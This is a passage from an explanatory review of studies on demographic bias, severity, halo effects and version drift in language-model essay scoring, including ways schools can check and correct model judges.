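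Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, had GPT-4o score 13,121 of these essays for ETS. They gave the model the scoring guide that the human raters used, but no scored examples. Neither the raters nor the model had information about the students' race.

| | Human average | GPT-4o average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
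| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |

These averages come from a June 2024 draft that ETS shared with The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, before the study appeared in a journal. White, Black and Hispanic students each lost about 0.9 points, roughly 0.2 points less than Asian American students. Adding 0.9 points to every score would correct the general harshness but leave Asian American students about 0.2 points short.

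### How strong writers can lose more

Johnson and Zhang do not know what caused the extra penalty. One possible cause, suggested in The Hechinger Report, is that GPT-4o rarely gives top scores. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three. It also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that humans had scored 5. Asian American students had the highest average score from human raters, so GPT-4o's lower scores for strong essays would affect them most.

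In an invented example, a model takes half a point off every essay that humans scored 3 and one and a half points off every essay they scored 5, regardless of who wrote it.

| | Essays scored 3 by humans | Essays scored 5 by humans | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Group B | 25 | 75 | 1.25 |

The model gives equally good essays the same score, whichever group wrote them. But good essays lose more points than weaker ones, and group B wrote more of the good essays, so it loses half a point more on average.

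This could explain the ETS result. Human raters scored Asian American students 0.6 points above the overall average, so a model that took off an extra third of a point for each additional point of human score would produce the whole gap. But among white, Black and Hispanic students, such a model should also have taken the most from the group with the highest human average. All three groups lost about the same amount, which counts against the explanation unless their human averages were also about the same.

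Comparing students with the same human score would be a better test. If Asian American students with a human score of 5 still lost more points than other students with a 5, the shortage of top scores could not be the whole explanation. If they lost the same amount, developers should work on how the model scores the best essays, because its scoring there is unfair to strong writers from every group.

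The direction of the error also depends on the system, since older scorers trained on human scores have sometimes given Asian students too much.

Scored examples might reduce the penalty. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received it. The model then scored about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0, another collection of US school essays. These essays were unpublished, unlike those in PERSUADE, which a model may already have seen in training. GPT-4o's average for each racial group was fairly close to the human average, and for Asian and Pacific Islander students the difference was not significant.

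Burleigh and colleagues call the bias minimal, but they counted a difference as meaningful only if it reached half a standard deviation, more than three times the limit of 0.15 that evaluators commonly use. GPT-4o also gave more 3s and 4s than the human raters, and no 6s. A model that gives nearly everyone a similar score will show small gaps between groups even if its scores are inaccurate.

Top scores were also rarer in ASAP 2.0. According to the instructions given to the model, 0.61% of essays had received a 6, compared with 5.6% in the ETS study. The smaller gap may therefore come from the essays rather than the scored examples.

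### Whether a model can recognise second-language writers

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer writers' gender and first language from the text alone of 5,592 PERSUADE essays. For gender, the model answered "uncertain" about 92% of the time. For first language, it gave a definite answer for almost every essay and was right 82% of the time on average across six writing tasks.

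About 90% of the students were native speakers of English, so a program that always answered "native" would have been right more often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better than such a program only on the essays about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and the model was right 86% of the time.

In a separate session, the researchers had GPT-4o score the same essays using the rubric and three scored examples. On essays where it had correctly identified the writer's first language, its average error was about 0.2 points larger for non-native writers than for native writers. On the other essays, its error was very slightly smaller for non-native writers. Gender made little difference.

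Features such as missing articles or unusual prepositions probably made some essays both easier to identify as second-language writing and harder for GPT-4o to score accurately. The experiment does not show that the model recognises second-language writers and then marks them down, because it made its guess in a different session, where the guess could not have affected the score. The 0.2-point figure measures only the size of the errors, not whether the scores were too high or too low.

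### First languages in the TOEFL essays

A larger study, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), does report a direction of bias. It used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study abroad, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. The scorer was Gemma 3, a general model from Google. Gayed had trained it further on 480 essays with human scores, so the results may not apply to zero-shot scoring.

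The public version of the TOEFL collection reports each essay's human score only as a band: low, medium or high. The model scored the essays in half-point steps up to 5. Within every band, it gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band.

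These differences put many essays in a different band from the one human raters had chosen. Of the essays that humans had rated high, the model also rated high 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Of the essays that humans had rated low, the model rated medium 51% of those by the European group, compared with 34% of those by the East Asian group.

The number of training essays from each language group does not explain the gap. Of the 480 essays, Korean speakers wrote 56 and Spanish speakers wrote 52, but the model scored Korean speakers low for their bands and Spanish speakers high.

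The gap may still reflect real differences in quality, because the bands are wide. The medium band covers human scores of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. Here are the correct scores for two invented groups whose essays are all in that band:

| | Scored 2.5 | Scored 3.0 | Scored 3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.15 |
| Group B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.85 |

A perfect scorer would find a gap of 0.3 points between these groups, about as large as the one in the study.

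Gayed leaves open whether the cause is bias or essay quality. The results for individual languages suggest that quality plays a part. Among essays that human raters placed in the same band, the model gave the highest scores to speakers of German, French, Hindi and Spanish and the lowest to speakers of Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Chinese. The first four groups also had the largest shares of essays in the high band, and the other four had the smallest. A group with a larger share of high-band essays probably also has better essays within each band.

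This pattern doesn't rule out bias, because the model's scores may also depend on habits of phrasing that matter little to human raters. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the original human scores or a second human rating of some of the essays.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Groups of students always differ in more than one way, so some researchers compare versions of the same answer instead. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar mistakes, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They had Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 score every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

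The essays lost points anyway:

| Rewritten version | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics and programming, the penalties were mostly close to zero. The mathematics result is weak evidence of fairness because both models gave most answers nearly perfect scores, which left little room for a difference to appear.

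The essay penalties may be partly deserved. Jadhav and colleagues assigned one human score to each question, so raters did not score the rewritten versions separately. Rewriting an argument about social policy in slang can remove a precise term or a qualification, whereas a mathematical step is still correct when written as "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Grammar mistakes and non-native phrasing usually leave the argument intact. Non-native phrasing still lowered scores by about a point, so at least some of the penalty is probably bias.

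Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate informal writing with poor content, because much of the informal text in their training data comes from social media and casual forums. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that models judge people by their dialect.

Teachers cannot rely on an instruction to ignore language when scoring essays, at least with models like these. A teacher can check this quickly by correcting the grammar of a few essays by hand, having the model score both versions and seeing whether the content marks change.

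### When the rubric covers language

Whether it is fair to lower a score for language errors depends on what the exam measures. TOEFL measures English, so a model scoring TOEFL essays should deduct something for errors, and the deduction is unfair only if it is larger than the rubric justifies. A history exam usually measures something other than language. Jadhav and colleagues excluded language from their criteria, so any deduction for it was wrong.

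*Content vs. Form* (2026) points out that writing scores reward both students' ideas and how they express them, so a gap in scores between richer and poorer students may come from either. The study uses language models to separate the two in essays by US students.

Separate scores for each criterion help to show whether a language penalty has gone too far. Suppose a student's essay on the mill strike exists in two versions, one in standard English and one with typical second-language errors. These are invented changes in score from the first version to the second:

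| Criterion | Human raters | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence | 0 | −0.5 |
| Organisation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Language | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both scorers correctly take off a point for language. The model unfairly takes off another point for evidence and organisation, which have not changed.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compares three general language models with PEG, a traditional scorer that measures more than 800 features of a text and has learned from a large number of past student essays. The study used 541 essays by US third- and fourth-graders (about 8 to 10 years old). Each essay had separate scores for six rubric criteria, including development of ideas, organisation, word choice and conventions such as spelling. Each general model received the rubric and five scored examples.

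This was their agreement with human raters on the total score, measured by QWK:

| Scorer | Other students | English learners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

PEG had the largest gap between English learners and other students. On a scale from 6 to 30, its scores were also off by about 0.7 points more for English learners, while the general models showed no significant such difference. But PEG agreed best with the human raters for both groups. A scorer with a smaller gap is not necessarily better for English learners, because the gap can be small when the scorer is less accurate for everyone else.

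The comparison changed when Huang and Wilson took into account students' proficiency, as measured by the human scores. Being an English learner then made a significant difference to the errors of all three general models but not to PEG's. The effects were small. English-learner status explained an extra 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the general models' errors, and 0.6% for PEG. These figures give little reason to prefer either kind of scorer.

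Only some of the remaining differences concerned language. GPT-4o's errors also differed between the groups on development of ideas, and Claude's and Gemini's errors differed on organisation. Second-language spelling and grammar should have little effect on those scores. The figures do not show whether the models were too harsh or too generous, so a school would still have to check the direction of the errors for each criterion.

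### Labels attached to the same essay

Teachers sometimes tell a model about a student, for example to get feedback at the right level. Warr, Oster and Isaac tested how this affects scores by giving ChatGPT the same writing with different descriptions of the student's race, social class and type of school. Mishra (2023) reports in *BAIS* that ChatGPT gave higher scores when the request mentioned race than when it did not, but that scores did not differ significantly between "Black" and "White". ChatGPT gave lower scores to students described as low-income or attending public schools than to those described as affluent and attending elite private schools.

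The label "Black" raised the score, but saying that the student "attended an inner-city school" lowered it. Mishra (2024) notes in *Racist or just biased?*, a post about the experiment, that Americans often associate the phrase "inner-city school" with Black neighbourhoods. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT 3.5 to avoid bias when a request mentions race openly, though they cannot prove it.

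The result resembles the dialect experiments, in which GPT-3.5 described African Americans favourably when asked about them but still judged their dialect harshly. However, "inner-city" also suggests poverty and a badly funded school, so a model biased only by class could also have lowered the score.

A subtler version changed only the student's taste in music. Slides by Warr on the New Mexico Legislature's website show two requests with the same writing sample. In one, the student likes classical music, and in the other, rap. Warr repeated each request many times, which is necessary because ChatGPT can give the same essay different scores.

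*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) gives an example without such repetition. ChatGPT scored a third-grader's story about astronauts for spelling, grammar and punctuation, once with the writer described as White and once as Black. It gave the "White" student one point out of two and mentioned "several" errors, but gave the "Black" student no points and mentioned "numerous" errors.

Hardy ran each request once, in May 2024, and offers the result as an illustration. If ChatGPT scored this story 0 half the time and 1 half the time, regardless of the label, one in four such pairs would show the same apparent bias against the Black student by chance. The example shows what biased scoring would look like to a teacher, but not how often it happens.

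### Class cues in mathematics answers

Students can also reveal their background in the answer itself. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* (2026) tested this with two sets of mathematics answers. In one set, the student's mother buys quinoa at Whole Foods, an expensive supermarket, while in the other she buys rice at Dollar General, a discount chain. Each set had four correct answers out of six, so both deserved 67%. Eight models graded each set 30 times.

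Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the upper-class version about 10 points higher on average, and GPT-4 Turbo about 2 points higher. GPT-4o mini scored the lower-class version 1 point higher, which could easily be chance. The other five models showed no difference, but only because they gave both versions full marks every time, even though two of the six answers were wrong. The lack of a gap is therefore weak evidence that they score fairly.

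The 10-point gap is large, but it comes from a single pair of answer sets. The cues also mixed class with ethnicity, since one version mentioned violin recitals and the other quinceañeras, a Latin American celebration of a girl's fifteenth birthday. In the published example, the answer to the shopping question is $23.03 in the upper-class version and $23.0 in the other. If the models saw the same difference, a strict grader had a reason unrelated to class to prefer the upper-class version. The test needs repeating with many pairs whose mathematics is identical to the last digit.

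### Feedback that changes with the student's label

A label can also affect the comments a student gets. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3 comment on 600 PERSUADE essays by eighth-graders. The basic request was to act as a middle-school English teacher and help the student revise. Other requests added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

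The researchers then looked for words that appeared significantly more often with one description than with another. These are some examples:

| Description | Compared with | More frequent words | Less frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | No description | spelling, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Black | White | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear |
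| Hispanic | White | cultural, family, English | evidence, claim, counterargument |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, feel | data, claim, detail |

The same essays got more praise and less criticism of their arguments when the student was labelled Black, Hispanic or Asian than when the student was labelled White. The Hispanic label also led to reminders about correct English. One comment on community service urged a student labelled Black to think about "young Black leaders".

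Some adaptation is reasonable. A teacher who mentions that a student is learning English may well want more feedback on grammar. But if grammar comments replace advice on evidence, the student gets less help with making an argument, which is the main purpose of an argumentative essay. Generous praise can also replace that advice, and a student who is praised has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

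To estimate the size of these changes, Tan and colleagues took the 20 most distinctive words for each description and calculated their share of the feedback, leaving out very common words and those specific to the essay topics. The English-learner label raised the share of its words from 4.9% to about 8.7%, and the label "Black" raised that of its words from 1.0% to about 2.9%. Because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback, some increase was certain, and the true effects are probably somewhat smaller.

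Replacing the labels with names associated with particular groups, such as Lakisha and Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects. Leaving out explicit labels should therefore prevent most of the change.

Earlier research found that teachers, especially white teachers, often praise minority students too much and hold back criticism. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models are picking up human biases. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

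Checking scores alone would miss this problem, because a student can get a fair mark and still receive worse advice. Phalen told Education Week that it is important to know whether a model personalises feedback the way teachers want. Teachers can avoid much of the guesswork by leaving out the label and naming the help they want, such as comments on verb tenses and the use of evidence.

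## Severity, halo effects and model updates in essay scoring

A model judge that treats every group of students alike can still score them all too low. It can also let one strong impression affect its scores on every criterion, or start scoring differently after an update. Testing specialists have long studied such errors in human raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used these specialists' methods to audit language models.

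### Twelve judges scoring the same essays

Sunkavalli had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, the exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. ENEM essays get 0 to 200 points on each of five criteria, such as formal written Portuguese and the use of arguments, for a maximum of 1,000. The other 1,400 essays came from ASAP, a collection of US school essays released in 2012. Each model scored every essay three times, except for one that scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider withdrew it before the English part.

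Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and tests before collecting any scores, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. The dated plan stayed in Sunkavalli's own files and went online only after the scoring, so readers have to trust the date. It helps that several predictions failed and that the paper reports those failures prominently.

### Separating an essay's quality from its scorer's severity

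Suppose two raters score three essays, and only essay 2 goes to both.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4 | 4 | – |
| Rater B | – | 3 | 3 |

Essay 1 appears to be better than essay 3, but rater B gave essay 2 one point less than rater A did. If rater B is always one point harsher, rater A would have given essay 3 a 4, and all three essays are equally good.

Many-facet Rasch measurement makes this kind of correction for thousands of scores at once. It predicts how likely a judge is to give the higher of two neighbouring scores, such as 120 instead of 80:

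log odds of the higher score = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − threshold

The threshold is how hard it is for any essay to get from the lower score to the higher one. Sunkavalli's version also has a small term for the first, second or third scoring. If an essay has a quality of 1 and the difficulty and threshold are both 0, the log odds for a judge with a severity of 0 are 1, so a score of 120 is about 2.7 times as likely as 80. For a judge with a severity of 1.5, the log odds are −0.5, and 120 is only 0.6 times as likely.

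A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores. An essay that every judge scores low gets a low quality value, and a judge that scores every essay low gets a high severity value. Sunkavalli defined zero severity as the level of the human scores.

The model did not fit the data very well, because each judge's five scores for an essay were more alike than the model assumes. This matters little for severity. Every judge scored the same ENEM essays, so their simple averages can be compared directly, and these rank the judges in the same order as the model does.

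### A gap of 219 points

The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human scores on average. The most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. The average gap between the two models, 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, would be large enough to require a third reader in the real exam. Two teachers score each essay, and a third steps in if their totals differ by more than 100 points, according to the Brazilian news site Itabira Online.

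All 12 judges nevertheless had similar correlations with the human scores, between .47 and .56. Subtracting 189 points from every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Here are two invented judges that rank five students identically, with a pass mark of 600:

| | Human score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 480 | 520 | 320 |
| Student 2 | 560 | 600 | 400 |
| Student 3 | 640 | 680 | 480 |
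| Student 4 | 720 | 760 | 560 |
| Student 5 | 800 | 840 | 640 |
| Number who pass | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Both judges' scores have a correlation of 1 with the human scores, but judge A passes a student who should fail, and judge B fails two who should pass.

QWK doesn't isolate severity either. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a QWK of 0.36 on the ENEM essays, although Opus was 71 points harsher.

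Sunkavalli also expected that correcting for severity would change which judges had the highest QWK. A few judges with adjacent ranks swapped places, but the changes were no larger than chance could produce. The test could detect only changes larger than about 0.11, so smaller ones remain possible. Severity matters for a pass mark, but this test gives no evidence that it matters for choosing the judge with the highest agreement.

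On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by at most 1%. This exaggerates the difference because it compares the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison, and by that measure the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

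Some newer models score more leniently than human raters. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0 on a six-point scale. Twelve scored below the human raters on average and six above, with differences from −0.49 to +0.28 points. All 18 clustered their scores too closely around the middle of the scale. Kimi K2.6 was only 0.01 points too low on average, because it scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

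Some of this pattern can come from errors in the human scores. If a rater scores an essay too high by mistake, it joins the "strong" group, and an accurate judge will seem harsh for scoring it lower. Sunkavalli checked for this on the ASAP essays by grouping them by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still favoured weak essays over strong ones in two of the four sets, but the pattern disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth. A developer therefore has to check for it on each exam.

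### How far to trust the human scores

The human scores for the ENEM essays came from two websites where students submit practice work, not from the real exam. In *Essay-BR*, Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura (2021) collected the essays from these sites and converted the scores to the ENEM scale. Each essay has only one set of scores, and nothing identifies the people who gave them.

If the websites' evaluators were more generous than ENEM's, a judge that scored 189 points below them could be much closer than that to ENEM's standard. This wouldn't affect the 219-point gap, which is a difference between the judges themselves.

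Random errors in the human scores also lower the correlations. In ASAP, two trained raters scored each essay, so the agreement between them indicates how much. Across its four sets, the best judge's correlation with one rater ranged from .51 to .69, while the second rater's correlation with that rater ranged from .62 to .77. On one set, the best judge's correlation was higher than the second rater's. The judges' rankings are therefore closer to human quality than the ENEM correlations suggest.

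### Halo effects

Students with good grammar often argue well too, so similar scores on several criteria do not prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, and then examined how far the actual scores differed from the predictions. If a judge scores both an essay's grammar and its arguments higher than predicted, these differences rise together. The measure of halo is the average correlation between the differences for each pair of criteria.

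The planned comparison seemed to show more halo in models. The judges averaged .26 on the ENEM essays, compared with .15 for trained human raters on two ASAP sets. But the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the same ASAP essays on the same criteria as the human raters:

| | Model judges | Two human raters |
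|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | .07 to .36 | .36 and .47 |
| ASAP set 8 | .27 to .58 | .53 and .59 |

No model judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, so there is no credible evidence that model judges exceed the range of trained raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open, for good reasons. The human raters' figures had been between .00 and .26 in the earlier calculation, which shows how much this measure depends on the method. Sunkavalli also admits that the second comparison might never have happened if the first had favoured the models.

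Halo can be a problem even at human levels, because a student who gets five nearly identical scores learns little about what to improve. Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced median halo from .31 to .16 across six cheaper judges, and five of the six improved. This method takes five calls per essay instead of one.

### One overall score or several

Criterion scores can also differ greatly in severity. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compares five open models on holistic scoring, which gives one overall score, and analytic scoring, which gives a score for each criterion. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.60 on the overall scores of the ASAP 2.0 essays and scored them only 0.05 points too low on average. On essays by English learners, scored on six criteria, its average QWK was 0.32. It scored grammar and conventions about one point too low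 on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points too low. Correcting only the total would leave the grammar scores too low and give those students misleading feedback.

This comparison involves different essays and different students, so the number of scores may not be the only reason for the gap. Sunkavalli asked the judges for a single total on some of the ENEM essays they had scored by criterion. Some judges became harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores, so the format alone can change severity.

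Neither study shows why the judges make these errors. Researchers traced some other cognitive biases to pretraining by varying how they trained the models. Sunkavalli compared only finished models, so the audit measures severity and halo but does not show that pretraining caused them.

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested 25 small models with no post-training. They took essays from a Taiwanese English exam and made versions with only one criterion damaged, such as grammar. For each model, they calculated how its internal values differed between the original and damaged essays. Adding the "grammar" difference back while the model scored an essay with damaged grammar raised the score, but adding the "vocabulary" difference raised it almost as much. On average, using the matching criterion improved the effect by only about 2%.

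A model can therefore blur the criteria together without post-training. The models may have learned this from human ratings, in which scores on different criteria also rise and fall together, but Huang and colleagues had no human scores for each criterion to compare with the models' scores. Most of these models also scored poorly, so better ones might keep the criteria apart.

### The wording of the rubric

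A rubric can be worded positively ("award a point for a relevant example") or negatively ("withhold the point if no relevant example appears"). Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, tested such differences in tone with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on ten US history essays. On a scale from 0 to 6, scores averaged 0.2 points above the human scores with a positive rubric and 1.2 points below them with a negative one. The original neutral rubric matched the human scores exactly most often, about 74% of the time.

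Ten essays are too few for a precise estimate. Pol and Xie used a program to confirm that the versions had similar meanings, but such a program may miss a small change that makes a rule stricter.

Strict rules seem to affect LLM grading more than a harsh tone does. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), 17 open models graded a programming exam taken by 570 students. Fourteen became unusable when a short instruction told them to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for work that does not run. Three gave almost everyone zero. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" but keeping the two scoring rules made little difference. On a second exam, the same instruction improved seven models, because they had been too generous before.

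A more detailed rubric doesn't always help either. In the comparison of holistic and analytic scoring, giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric instead of a short instruction raised its QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 for overall scores but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 for the six separate criteria. Sunkavalli found that rewording the rubric barely changed how the judges ranked by severity in Portuguese but changed the ranking considerably in English. A school that edits its rubric should therefore measure the judge's severity again.

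### When the provider updates the model

Severity can also change when nobody at the school has changed anything. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays:

| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

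All five changes were larger than chance would produce. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two school years, its average score would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. The judges ran on Amazon's servers, so differences in the software there may have contributed to the changes.

Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change severity but not QWK, which would make the problem hard to notice. But QWK also changed in four of the five pairs. It fell by about 0.11 from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so the newer model agreed less with the human scores. Rangel and Davalos also found a drop, from 0.60 for GLM-5.2 to 0.50 for GLM-5.3. Some newer models do much better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75, about the level of agreement between two human raters, though on only 50 essays.

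A school can detect a change with little effort by keeping 20 essays and scoring them with both versions of the model. It subtracts the old score from the new one for each essay and tests whether the average difference is zero. This check detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100 essays. If the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, chance typically moves the average of 20 essays by about 11 points, which can hide a 19-point change. With 100 essays, chance moves the average by only about 5 points.

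The 20 essays need no human scores, because the check compares the model with its earlier version. The school does have to save the earlier version's scores in advance, because it may lose access to that version, as Sunkavalli did with Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study.

### Correcting severity with anchor essays

A school can correct a judge's severity by having people score a sample of its own essays, called anchor essays. If the judge scores them 150 points too low on average, the school adds 150 points to all its scores. In Sunkavalli's tests on other essays, the judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors and to 160 with 100, so the first 10 gave most of the improvement.

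The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was much larger. Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges, gave 56% of all students a failing score when their human score was above the pass mark of 600. After a correction with 100 anchors, this share fell to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so its decision was still wrong for about a quarter of the students. The correction adds the same number to every score, so it cannot fix errors that differ from essay to essay. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after correction.

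Stretching the scores to match the spread of the human ones can make them less accurate, because it also magnifies the model's mistakes. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested both corrections on psychology coursework from three UK universities. Adding 3.9 points to Claude Opus 4.6's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points out of 100. Stretching them as well increased QWK further but raised the error to 7.6.

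A correction can also bring a judge's scores closer to those of human raters by relying on essay length. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to combine three models' scores with essay length, which raised QWK to 0.76. A formula using length alone reached 0.69, higher than any of the 18 open models without correction. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for important decisions because students could gain marks by writing more.

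### Why averaging repeated scores does not remove bias

As with human raters, averaging a judge's repeated scores reduces random error but not severity:

typical error² = severity² + random variance ÷ number of scores

In Sunkavalli's data, the random variance was about 1,900, or a standard deviation of about 43 points. If a judge is 150 points too severe, using one score per essay gives a typical error of 156 points. Averaging three scores reduces the error to 152 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 150. The formula leaves out consistent differences between the judge's scores and people's scores on particular essays, which averaging repeated scores also doesn't remove.

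Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In the UK study, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all marked too high or all marked too low on 63% of the assignments, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent. Some of this overlap may come from the human marks, because one wrong human mark makes all three models look wrong in the same direction. Averaging the three models' marks was not reliably more accurate than using the best single model at any of the universities, but it avoided the need to find out which model was best.

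## Scoring systems trained on essays written by a model

Training an automated scorer takes hundreds of essays that people have already scored, and some kinds are scarce. Few students write essays that earn the top score, and small groups of students contribute few essays at any level. Developers can fill these gaps with synthetic essays written by a language model. If those essays are biased, the scorer could learn the bias and apply it to real students. Training a scorer on them is therefore the most direct test of whether bias in generated content passes into scores.

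In 2026, ETS researchers published two studies of automated scorers trained partly on essays written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In both, these scorers agreed with human raters about as well as scorers trained only on student essays, and they over-scored students less. Neither study tested for political slant.

### How a requested score becomes the true score

Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, used seven writing tasks from PERSUADE, the collection of US school essays described earlier. They set aside a third of the student essays on each task for testing and then worked in four steps:

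1. They showed GPT-4 or GPT-4o five student essays with the same score, such as 2, and described writing at that level. For a 2, the description included random typos and weak critical thinking.
2. They asked for new essays on the same task that would also receive a 2.
3. They recorded 2 as the true score of each new essay, without having a human rater check it.
4. They trained a small language model, DeBERTa-V3-XSmall, to predict the scores of a mixture of student and synthetic essays.

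GPT-4 supplied roughly 120 essays per task for each score from 1 to 6, and GPT-4o roughly 275. Training then minimised the average squared error over the whole mixture:

average error = student share × error on student essays + synthetic share × error on synthetic essays

Even when Zhang and colleagues used all the available student essays, the GPT-4o essays made up more than half of the training mixture. The scores GPT-4o was asked to aim for therefore had more weight in training than the scores from human raters.

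If the essays GPT-4o writes as examples of a 5 are worth only a 4, the scorer learns to give a 5 to work worth a 4. This error inflates everyone's scores. It becomes a social bias if the mislabelled essays mostly resemble one group's writing or take one political position.

### Agreement with human raters

These are the average QWKs on the student essays set aside for testing, over all seven tasks:

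| Student essays used in training | Student essays only | With GPT-4 essays added | With GPT-4o essays added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (about 180 to 290 per task) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 100% (about 910 to 1,450 per task) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The 0.79 is low mainly because of one task, about a cowboy who travelled overseas by ship, where adding GPT-4o essays cut the QWK from 0.77 to 0.61. On the Electoral College task, adding them raised the QWK from 0.79 to 0.82. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the scorers comparable overall.

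With only 20% of the student essays, adding synthetic essays slightly lowered average agreement, even though they should help most when student essays are scarce. Developers therefore have little reason to use them to make scores more accurate, at least with these generators, and fairness is a better argument for them.

### Whether the synthetic essays resemble student essays

Zhang and colleagues first used e-rater, an ETS program that measures features such as grammar errors and sentence variety, to compare the synthetic essays with the students' essays. The synthetic essays had similar sentence structures but were somewhat shorter and used longer words.

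A second test found larger differences. The researchers took 32 to 49 unused synthetic essays per task, scored them with the trained scorers, and compared the results with the requested scores. These are the QWKs for scorers trained with all the available student essays:

| Essays being scored | Scorers trained on student essays only | Scorers trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 essays | 0.29 to 0.69 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
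| GPT-4o essays | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.91 to 0.97 |

The student-only scorers had reached 0.77 to 0.89 on real student essays, so their poor results on GPT-4 essays suggest that GPT-4's essays differ from student writing. Either the essays do not have the requested quality, or they have it but look unlike student essays of the same quality. The student-only scorers were also trained on few essays with scores of 1, 5 or 6, while half of the essays the researchers requested from GPT-4 were meant to have those scores. This mismatch cannot fully explain the poor results, because the GPT-4o essays had a similar spread of scores and the same scorers did well on them in four of the seven tasks.

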